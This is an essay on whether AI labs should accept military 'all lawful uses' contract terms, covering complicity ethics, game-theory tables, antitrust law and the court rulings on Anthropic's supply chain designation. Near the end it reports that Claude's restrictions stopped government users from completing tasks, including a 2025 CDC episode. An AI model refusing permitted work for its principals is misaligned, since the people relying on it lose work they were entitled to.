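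Governments use the same excuse when they sell weapons. After Hong Kong's police fired British-made tear gas at protesters in 2014, Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, said they could have bought it from the United States. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, applies this reasoning to an example from the philosopher Victor Tadros. A soldier is about to kill a villager and offers a traveller some jellybeans to do it instead. Accepting is surely wrong, even though the villager dies either way. Christensen suggests that a seller who reasons like Hammond is treating other people's vulnerability as an opportunity for profit. That seems a fairer description of a lab than of George, who has children to feed. But Christensen points out that the traveller must kill to get his jellybeans, while an arms exporter is paid whether or not the buyer ever turns the weapons on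 innocent people. Likewise, a lab that signs an "all lawful uses" clause is paid whether or not its model is ever used to harm innocent people. Christensen adds that an extra seller may make a practical difference, because competition can lower prices and let the buyer afford more.

In *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit tried to explain how people can act wrongly when none of them makes a difference alone. In one example, two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit argues that an act that makes nobody worse off by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a group of acts that together cause harm. He defines the responsible group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If four labs supply models for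 bulk surveillance and any one model would have been enough, all four belong to the group, and each has acted wrongly. This could easily happen, since the Pentagon wants several companies' models on one platform.

It is less clear what follows when one lab replaces another. Both of Parfit's gunmen fire, but if Anthropic refuses and OpenAI supplies, the labs that would have replaced OpenAI have not yet acted, and it is hard to say whether they belong to the group.

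Four years later Parfit withdrew the principle. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that it is enough to consider the expected effects of each person's own act. He compared people stuck with a bad outcome that none can improve alone to walkers in a flat valley. If they lose nothing by moving, and there is any chance that enough others will move too, each should move. On this reasoning, a lab should refuse whenever it loses nothing by refusing and its rivals might also refuse.

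A lab usually loses something by refusing. Let *q* be the chance that its refusal is what prevents the surveillance, *H* the harm prevented and *c* the loss from refusing, including any extra harm from a worse substitute. Leaving other side effects aside, a consequentialist should refuse if *qH* is greater than *c*. If *q* is 5%, the harm must be more than 20 times the loss, which is easy to believe of surveillance across a whole country. If *q* is 0.1%, the harm must be more than 1,000 times the loss, and the answer depends on estimates that nobody can make well. Williams and the consequentialist can therefore agree that a lab should refuse in many real cases. They disagree when *q* is zero and no side effect favours refusing, because only Williams still sees a reason to refuse.

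### Hypocritical, naive or partial

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, complained that everyone who had wanted government control of AI was now against it. Wiblin, who has called for government oversight for years, replies that people may care how a government uses its control as well as whether it has any. Someone can support a fire chief's power to close streets and still object when the chief closes them to collect bribes. This answers the charge as Andreessen put it, but a narrower version still applies to people who would defend a vendor's limits only under an administration they dislike. They should ask whether they would also defend a lab that refused, for reasons they do not share, to help a government they trust.

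The charge of naivety comes from Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. Thompson argues that if AI is as powerful as Amodei's comparison to nuclear weapons suggests, no government will let a private company set conditions on its use, so Anthropic had to submit or expect the government to try to destroy it. Wiblin answers that a powerful government's behaviour can be predictable and still be unacceptable. He also doubts that the Pentagon was acting on a fear of private companies holding such power. A government with that fear would have proposed rules for the whole industry, he argues, but this one punished one company and offered looser terms to others.

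Thompson was right that the government would retaliate, and his prediction was closer than those of many of Anthropic's supporters. Shortly before the deadline, Zvi reported that prediction markets gave a supply chain risk designation a 16% chance, and he thought the Pentagon had probably moved on from the idea. Amodei had at least been warned. Wiblin expected Anthropic to have a good chance in court and to set a precedent that would protect other AI companies, but the courts are now split, so that protection is uncertain. Thompson has so far been wrong about how much damage the government could do, since the company has survived and was back in talks at the White House within two months.

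Wiblin also answers the charge that a vendor's veto is undemocratic, which depends on who should set the limits, but he does not address the complaint that Anthropic's limits are partial. A reader of Anthropic's statement on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether the company thinks mass surveillance of people outside America is "just fine", since it refused only the domestic kind and supports lawful foreign intelligence work. One reason to put domestic surveillance first is that a government that watches its own citizens can use what it learns against the voters, journalists and opponents who might remove it from office. This does not explain why foreigners should get no protection. If Anthropic would be complicit in reading the files of a million people in Ohio, it is hard to see why it would not be complicit in doing the same to a million people in Portugal.

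Another reader noticed that Anthropic presents surveillance as a moral line but treats autonomous weapons as "not wrong but early". This matters for the argument about complicity because George thinks nobody should develop chemical weapons, while Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons is closer to that of an engineer who will not ship a car with bad brakes. The engineer is right to refuse even if another company would ship the car, but the objection no longer applies once the brakes are fixed.

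Amodei has another reason, which would still hold if models improved. As Zvi summarises it, a human in the loop might refuse an illegal order or report it. A third reader of Anthropic's public statement made the related point that dictators have always depended on soldiers who might refuse to fire on their own people. A perfectly reliable weapon would make it more likely that such orders are carried out, because it would obey every one. The statement touches on this argument in only one sentence, about the critical judgment that professional troops exercise.

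## The case that refusals work only when labs act together

Anthropic refused alone, and OpenAI agreed to supply the classified systems on the day of the deadline. Earlier that week, Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* had urged OpenAI, Google and xAI to join Anthropic in rejecting the "all lawful uses" clause. Only a few frontier models exist, so a military that wants one has few companies to choose from. In the article's words, "That scarcity creates leverage, but only if it is exercised collectively." On this view, a single refusal may achieve little, but rivals could choose not to sell.

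### Why each lab is tempted to sign

Suppose two labs have models good enough for the Pentagon, and each must either refuse the clause or sign it. The numbers are illustrative scores for how well each lab does, with Lab A's first:

| | Lab B refuses | Lab B signs |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A refuses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A signs** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both labs refuse, the Pentagon still needs a model and has to accept their limits to get one, so each lab scores 3. If only one signs, it gets all the business and the government's goodwill and scores 4, while the other scores 0. If both sign, they share the business but give up their limits, and each scores 1.

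Lab A does better by signing, whether Lab B signs or refuses. If B refuses, A gets 4 by signing and 3 by refusing. If B signs, A gets 1 by signing and 0 by refusing. B is in the same position, so both sign and get 1 each, even though both would get 3 by refusing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to refuse doesn't help, because each lab gains by breaking it.

Anthropic has used similar reasoning about slowing AI development. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, quotes the company's warning that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation Anthropic wants.

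The outcome can change if signing alone is less attractive. Suppose it scores 2 instead of 4:

| | Lab B refuses | Lab B signs |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A refuses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Lab A signs** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B refuses, A now gets 3 by refusing and only 2 by signing, so neither lab gains by signing alone. But joint signing is also stable, because a lab that refuses while the other signs still gets 0 rather than 1. The result depends on whether each lab trusts the other to refuse. If A thinks B will refuse with probability *p*, refusing is worth 3*p* on average and signing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so refusing is better when *p* is above one half.

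The case therefore depends largely on whether a lab gains by undercutting the others. Just Security argues that it does not, because the lab's later safety promises would lose credibility and it could share the blame for harms it had no way to audit, as Facebook did over ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. The surge in ChatGPT uninstalls after OpenAI's deal suggests that undercutting does harm a lab. But OpenAI signed the deal, so its managers presumably expected the company to gain more than it lost, or did not think they were giving up any limits.

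Labs also face this choice more than once, since contracts come up for renewal. Even if signing alone scores 4, a lab may refuse if it expects its rival to respond by signing in every later round. Let *d* be how much a lab values each round relative to the one before. Refusing together forever is worth 3/(1 − *d*), while signing alone is worth 4 now and 1 in each later round, or 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Refusing is at least as good once *d* reaches one third, a fairly low threshold. But the calculation assumes that later rounds resemble the first. A company whose model is already built into classified systems has an advantage in the next contract, which makes signing early more attractive.

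### A penalty for refusing, and a third supplier

The Pentagon threatened to punish refusal as well as withhold business. In the case where signing alone scores 2, suppose punishment subtracts a penalty *F* from a lab's score. If the government punishes every lab that refuses, a lab should refuse only when *p* is above (1 + *F*)/2. If it punishes a lab only for refusing alone, the threshold is (1 + *F*)/(2 + *F*).

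| Penalty (*F*) | Trust needed if the government punishes every refuser | Trust needed if it punishes only a lone refuser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 60% |
| 1 | refusing never pays | 67% |
| 4 | refusing never pays | 83% |

A penalty on every refuser removes the incentive to refuse together once it reaches 1, because joint refusal then scores no more than the 2 a lab gets for signing alone. A penalty on a lone refuser never fully removes that incentive, but it means each lab needs to be surer that the other will refuse. While every good lab holds out, only the threat against a lone refuser is believable, since a government that needs a frontier model cannot blacklist every lab that makes one. The designation of Anthropic showed the other labs that the threat was serious. The designation has so far survived in the Washington appeals court, where Anthropic asked for a rehearing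 in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

Labs that refuse together lose their leverage if even one other supplier of adequate quality is willing to sign. If a third such lab signs regardless of what A and B do, the Pentagon no longer needs either of them. Refusing together then earns A and B 0 each instead of 3, so both do better by signing. The government can also punish every refuser and still have a supplier. Joint refusal therefore works only if every adequate lab holds out. If there are three such labs, each with an independent 90% chance of holding out, the chance that all three do is only 73%.

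In February 2026, it mattered whether a substitute for Claude was adequate. xAI had already accepted the clause, but its model, Grok, was "not seen as a wholesale alternative to Claude", according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). A senior official had also conceded that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. Just before the deadline, the labs probably still had some leverage, but it depended on OpenAI and Google holding out. By signing, OpenAI gave the Pentagon a way to drop Anthropic "without overly disrupting national security", as Zvi wrote in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*. If both companies had held out, the Pentagon would have had to compromise, wait for Grok or an open-weight model to improve, or try to compel supply by law. The leverage might have lasted months, but probably not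 years.

The tables fit Anthropic's rivals better than they fit Anthropic. Anthropic refused after xAI had signed and despite an explicit threat, so it must have valued keeping its limits, or its reputation for keeping them, at more than the 0 that the tables assign to a lone refuser. A lab with those priorities will refuse no matter what the others do. The argument for acting together applies to labs that would like to refuse but fear being undercut.

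### What the labs and their employees tried

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to a joint stand on February 26. He told staff in a memo that the dispute was "an issue for the whole industry" and that OpenAI had long opposed using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Axios noted that if other leading firms followed, the top American AI companies would be taking a collective position on government use of their technology for the first time. But Altman also wrote that he was seeking a deal for classified work. The next morning he told CNBC that OpenAI shared a few limits with Anthropic and that other companies "independently agree with" them (Bond and Brumfiel, 2026, *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*), and that night he announced the deal.

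Altman then asked the Pentagon to "offer these same terms to all AI companies", according to Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it had also asked the government to try to resolve things with Anthropic. Equal terms could reduce the pressure to undercut rivals, because no lab would win business by accepting weaker limits. But they would also set the common standard at what the Pentagon had already accepted, and the Pentagon would decide whether to keep offering it. OpenAI said the Pentagon planned a working group with leaders from the frontier labs, where the labs could discuss such questions together, though with the Pentagon, their customer, present.

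In the tables, "refuse" means the same thing for both labs, but the request showed that labs can disagree about what it means. OpenAI said it had Anthropic's two red lines and a third of its own, yet it accepted a contract allowing "all lawful purposes". Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) reported that the contract, as first announced, did not explicitly prohibit collecting Americans' publicly available information, a prohibition Anthropic considered crucial. OpenAI added wording on commercially acquired data a few days later. Two labs can therefore sincerely announce the same principle and still disagree about which contract violates it. To refuse together, they would have to agree on the wording they will not sign, which is much harder than agreeing that mass surveillance is bad.

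Employees of the rival labs were more direct in an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the Pentagon's demands to use their models for the two purposes Anthropic had ruled out. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reported 175 early signatories from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. The total later reached nearly a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean to ask for the same limits on Gemini.

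The open letter, quoted in HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*, accuses Pentagon officials of making each company afraid that the other will give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The Pentagon was negotiating with OpenAI, Google and xAI at the same time, so it knew more about each lab's position than the labs knew about one another's. A senior official told Axios that the administration was confident OpenAI and Google would accept the clause, but people familiar with the talks said this was far from clear. A lab that heard only the official's version would have had good reason to sign first.

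But better information helps only if signing alone scores less than 3. If it scores 4, a lab that learns its rival will refuse does best by signing. The letter may have mattered more as a warning to managers that they would lose their own engineers' goodwill by signing, which lowers that score. Google had already withdrawn from one Pentagon project in 2018 after an internal revolt. A thousand signatures are few compared with Google's workforce of well over 100,000, but they would matter more if most came from the people who build its models.

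Other workers tried to get more companies to refuse. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) describes a letter from unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Microsoft. The groups urged these companies to refuse too if they "or the frontier labs they invest in" signed further Pentagon contracts. The companies run much of the computing that AI models need, so their refusal could constrain a lab willing to sell. None of the letters stopped OpenAI from signing.

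On March 9, after the designation and hours after Anthropic sued, 37 engineers, researchers and other staff of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting the company, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*. Dean was among them. They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness", as Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*. On March 13, employees of the two companies filed another brief in the Washington appeals court, in their personal capacities. By opposing the penalty for refusing, the briefs would help any lab that wanted to refuse later, but they did not commit Google or OpenAI to refuse anything.

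### When refusing together breaks antitrust law

Lab executives might have gone further if they could have met and agreed on a common position, but American antitrust law makes that dangerous. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts judge such agreements in two main ways. They usually condemn deals among competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without examining the effects (the per se rule). They assess most other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm (the rule of reason).

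An agreement among competitors not to supply a customer is a group boycott, and courts have applied both approaches to boycotts. The closest precedent is *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). Lawyers paid by Washington, DC, to defend poor clients jointly stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees, which it did within about two weeks. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se, even though the customer was a government and the lawyers said better pay would improve their clients' defence.

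Labs could point out that those lawyers wanted more money for themselves. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Court had protected a boycott of white merchants by Black residents of a Mississippi county demanding equal rights. Labs that gave up contracts to prevent surveillance could say their motive was closer to the residents'. But the residents were customers, and the labs are competing sellers, each of which gains if the others promise not to undercut it. Felstead notes that courts sometimes avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement, so the labs might at least get a full hearing.

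Labs that agree to refuse together may not be able to defend the agreement on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because antitrust law treats competition as good and does not let competitors argue otherwise. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to reject an "all lawful uses" clause might therefore be illegal, however good their reasons were. The Justice Department, which is defending the Pentagon against Anthropic's lawsuit, can bring both civil and criminal antitrust cases. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can bring only civil ones.

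A September 2026 case shows how easily labs can be sued for allegedly coordinating. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to AI services accused the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The suit does not concern military terms. Much of the alleged coordination took place in public on September 12, when Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown and leaders of the other three companies agreed the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement by senior employees about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

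The complaint's allegations are unproven and may fail. But Altman's February statements about shared red lines were also public expressions of agreement, and a lawyer could have used them the same way if several labs had then refused the Pentagon. His remark that other companies "independently" agreed was legally prudent, whether or not he chose the word for that reason.

Labs face the least antitrust risk when they act independently. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself, and Felstead concludes that truly voluntary pauses raise little antitrust concern because there is no agreement. By the same reasoning, each lab can publish its own usage policy, explain it and refuse contracts that violate it, even if every rival does the same. Published policies also give labs some of the information that the open letter called for them to have. However, a lab can quickly change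 its policy. It could make that harder on its own, for instance by writing the limit into its corporate charter.

A standards body could help with weapons. Labs and outside experts could define how reliably a model must identify targets before anyone uses it without human approval, and each lab could then decide whether to require that standard. This fits Anthropic's objection that current models are not reliable enough, but it fits surveillance much less, because testing can't resolve an objection about rights. If all the members promised to boycott customers who ignored the standard, the antitrust problem would also return. The industry's existing safety group, the Frontier Model Forum, did not include xAI when Felstead listed its members, so the first lab to accept the clause would have been outside the group.

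An explicit waiver would remove more of the risk. In his September essay Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said the labs need not wait for one. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. The administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Those exchanges were about slowing development. A waiver for refusing military terms would be even harder to get, because the labs would be asking the government for permission to boycott it.

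For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts in November how the law should treat competing labs that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most of them also rejected a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another cited the engineers' case as a reason not to weigh safety against lost competition at all. The question was not about refusing a customer, but the experts' suspicion of private agreements would apply there too.

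Guidance could come in a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, notes that the department issued several such letters to medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that a letter makes later enforcement less likely without ruling it out. For now the labs have little guidance. The federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and were still working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

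Competitors are free to lobby together. Even the subscribers suing the labs say they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cannot safely agree with each other to refuse the two uses, but they could jointly ask for a law against them, which would also bind xAI.

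## The case that government, and not a vendor, should set the limits

A lab that asks Congress to ban a use accepts that elected officials should have the last word. The Pentagon takes this principle further, arguing that until Congress passes such a ban, the military may do whatever existing law allows, and a company that sells it software should not add its own restrictions.

### Elected officials, operations and existing law

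Trump and Hegseth made this case on February 27 in angry posts, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California later reproduced. Their argument is serious, though the abuse in the rest of the posts obscures it. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the military obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

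Decisions about force and surveillance trade some people's safety against other people's lives and liberty, and in a democracy voters should be able to remove whoever makes those decisions. They can vote out a president, and Congress can cut a defence secretary's budget, change the law or impeach him. Voters can't remove Amodei, even if one of his limits leads to soldiers' deaths. The argument should also appeal to people who distrust the present Pentagon. The owner of another lab might refuse to let the military use a model to defend Estonia, and anyone who would object to that can't defend Anthropic merely by saying that vendors may set conditions.

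A vendor's limits can also create uncertainty in operations, because someone has to interpret them and hard cases may come up in an emergency. Is it mass surveillance to search the messages of the 40,000 people whose phones were near an attack? Does a system that shoots down incoming missiles faster than anyone could approve each shot count as a fully autonomous weapon? A commander who has to settle such questions with a company's lawyers may lose time needed to act. The problem grows with the number of suppliers. If an operation depends on 20 suppliers, each with an independent 2% chance of disputing some use of its product, the chance of at least one dispute is 33%.

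Finally, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, according to a report carried by WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If so, Anthropic's clause would forbid nothing new and would only make the company, which has no public mandate, a second interpreter of the law. And if the law is too weak, Congress can strengthen it for every supplier at once.

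The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, makes a narrower version of this argument. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the Washington appeals court, where 15 briefs supported Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that sells the military a "mission-critical" system and then "reserves control over lawful military uses".

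### Declining a sale, and who decides what is lawful

Anthropic replies that it never claimed a say over operations. In his February 26 statement, Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move its work to another vendor. Unlike a veto, a seller's refusal to supply part of a sale leaves the buyer free to get that part elsewhere, build it, or ask Congress for power to compel supply.

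The charge of a veto is also hard to reconcile with Hegseth's boast that he had many other vendors. A veto would give Anthropic's refusal a large effect, which it can't have if rivals can supply the same capability. Both claims could be true only for a limited time, while Claude was the only model of its kind on the classified systems and Anthropic's refusal could hold up some uses until a replacement was installed.

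Thayer's version avoids this problem because it concerns dependence. It is persuasive against a vendor that can reinterpret its terms or switch off its product in the middle of an operation. It is much weaker against the two limits that Anthropic wrote down in advance, that the Pentagon accepted in July 2025, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing on systems it could not see. If the Pentagon had broken those terms, Anthropic could have complained or sued for breach of contract, but the software would have kept running. The best evidence for the Pentagon here is Michael's account of the December meeting. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said officials would have to call for any exception, which would be worse in a war than a fixed limit.

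The claim that the law already constrains use has a larger weakness. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the Pentagon's own lawyers are the first to decide what is lawful, and the public often doesn't learn what they decided. In one of his emails, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon on this point.

One past case gives reason for caution. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under a statute that let the government demand records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government read that word to cover nearly everyone's calls, and a secret court agreed. Americans learned of this reading only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the programme, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised it. Between 2006 and 2015, a supplier bound by an "all lawful uses" clause would have had little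 ground to object. Judges as well as officials had approved the programme, and the system did eventually correct itself. But until the leak, voters didn't know how the government had interpreted the law, so they could not punish it for that decision.

Commercial data raises the same problem today. In 2021 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think it needed a warrant to buy location data from Americans' phones. Three years earlier the Supreme Court had held that police generally need a warrant to get similar records from a phone company. The agency's reading of the law may be right, but it permits much of the analysis that Anthropic wanted to rule out.

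On weapons, the executive both writes and interprets the rule. The directive on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's own policy, and a defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. The demand for "any lawful use" also came from one appointed official's memorandum, and no legislature voted on it. The democratic argument for letting government set the limits is therefore strong when Congress sets one, but much weaker when a secretary demands that there be none.

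None of this makes Anthropic a better authority. Its executives decide for themselves what "mass surveillance" means, and they too could change their minds in private. The argument from democracy gives the Pentagon a good reason to reject a vendor's terms and buy elsewhere, but it does not show that the Pentagon may also punish the vendor, which was the question before the courts.

### Two laws for excluding a supplier

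Hegseth's determination of March 3 relied on two statutes. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that the designations were separate and made under separate powers, and it had filed a case against each on March 9. According to Lawfare, when Hegseth announced his decision, no court had interpreted either statute, and the government was not known to have used either against an American company. The two laws are similar, but the outcome of both cases depended on a few words that differ between them.

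| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | National Defense Authorization Act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions "or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it |
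| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none | The agency must give notice and hear a response first, unless the need is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only |
| Result | Judge Lin set the designation aside on August 27 | The court upheld the exclusion on September 25 |

Both laws require the secretary to find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

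### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled on three actions together: Trump's order to every federal agency, Hegseth's post telling military contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic, and the formal designation under § 3252. She found that they were retaliation for speech, which the First Amendment forbids.

To win on that claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government did not dispute the second point. Lin relied largely on officials' words for the third. Hegseth had complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memorandum listed the company's dealings with the press among the reasons its risk level had risen.

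The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly. Lin found that it had not. Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude and gave the company a security clearance, and nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. The government had also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. Signing the clause would not have removed that risk, so it was hard to believe that refusing to sign had created it.

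The government has more freedom to react to speech when it acts as a customer than when it acts as a regulator. Lin held that it had gone well beyond the role of a customer by barring Anthropic from every agency and ordering private companies to boycott it. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the looser test that applies when the government is a customer. She also inferred that officials wanted to make a public example of the company. The purpose of such an example is to deter others, presumably other AI companies and contractors. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when she asked whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

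Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. Officials had labeled it an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work without first telling it why or letting it respond. An emergency could have excused this, but she found no evidence of one. A warning would probably have helped, because Michael mainly feared that Anthropic could disable Claude during a mission, and that fear was based on a misunderstanding the company could have cleared up.

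Lin read § 3252 as aimed at hidden sabotage, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms, however stubbornly. Officials had also skipped steps that the law requires. They gave Congress no discussion of less intrusive measures. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it. He did so while still negotiating with Anthropic, one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

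Lin ruled against Anthropic on one main point, rejecting its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also said repeatedly that the Pentagon may choose its own AI vendor and may lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. She therefore accepted the argument from democracy as far as it concerns what the government buys. Conservatives were divided on the rest of her ruling. Thayer thought she gave too little weight to uncertainty in operations, while Calvert criticised officials for making flimsy allegations and attacking a company on social media (*Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, American Enterprise Institute, 2026).

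### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and Judge Henderson's dissent

In April, all three judges on the D.C. Circuit panel refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted by MeriTalk) against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

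On September 25 Rao joined Judge Gregory Katsas in upholding the exclusion under § 4713. The D.C. Circuit's opinion (2026) relies heavily on the statute's wording. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the definitions the judges used, in which to "manipulate" a product is to "skillfully arrange, operate, or control" it, and to "deny" a function is to "decline to grant or allow" it. Under these definitions, Anthropic controls its product in a way that could deny the Pentagon a function, because it trains Claude to decline certain tasks. The majority did not doubt that the company meant well, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

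Anthropic answered that it cannot turn off a model it has delivered. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old systems "trapped in amber" forever (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The judges also thought Hegseth could reasonably prefer a clean break to examining every contractor's use of Claude.

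The two courts drew different lessons from the same incidents. The majority noted that Claude's restrictions had stopped government users from completing tasks "on more than one occasion". In California, the government's lawyers stressed a 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but Lin pointed out that the agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The majority also treated an Anthropic executive's question about the Maduro raid as a dispute that left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed, while Lin saw a single question that led to nothing. These readings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts were assessing different risks. Lin was looking for signs that Anthropic might commit sabotage, and the incidents are poor evidence of that. The majority needed only a risk that Claude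 would not do what the Pentagon wanted, and an innocent refusal can be evidence of that risk.

Anthropic's constitutional claims failed too. The majority accepted that the company's advocacy for AI safety is protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing an essential contract term. On due process, the majority held that the need to act quickly allowed the Pentagon to hear Anthropic's objections afterwards. It also held that any error in skipping the advance notice that § 4713 requires was harmless, because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its reasons on March 19 and considered the company's response before Hegseth refused on June 3 to change his mind. This is generous to the Pentagon, since an official who has already announced a "final" decision is less likely to be persuaded than one still deciding.

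Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the statute's definition of a supply chain risk alongside the nearby terms "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and reasoned that it means "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". The law's history also suggested to her that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors". On her reading, a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes falls outside the definition. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary states that she thought Anthropic "did fall within" the definition, but a "not" seems to be missing, because the passages that CCIA and Bot Mutiny quote from her opinion argue the opposite.

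She also said that, under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction on its product poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating the product if the Pentagon finds the restriction unreasonable. Whichever company replaces Anthropic, she said, will have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The wording gives the majority some support. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the earlier law had "an adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs. But the majority's definition is far too broad. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with making biological weapons, and every software company skilfully arranges its own product. If that is enough, the definition covers almost everyone, and the only real limit is the secretary's judgment that an exclusion is necessary, to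 which the court gave great deference. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, calls the decision a possible tool of coercion, though it had joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

### What Anthropic may not do now

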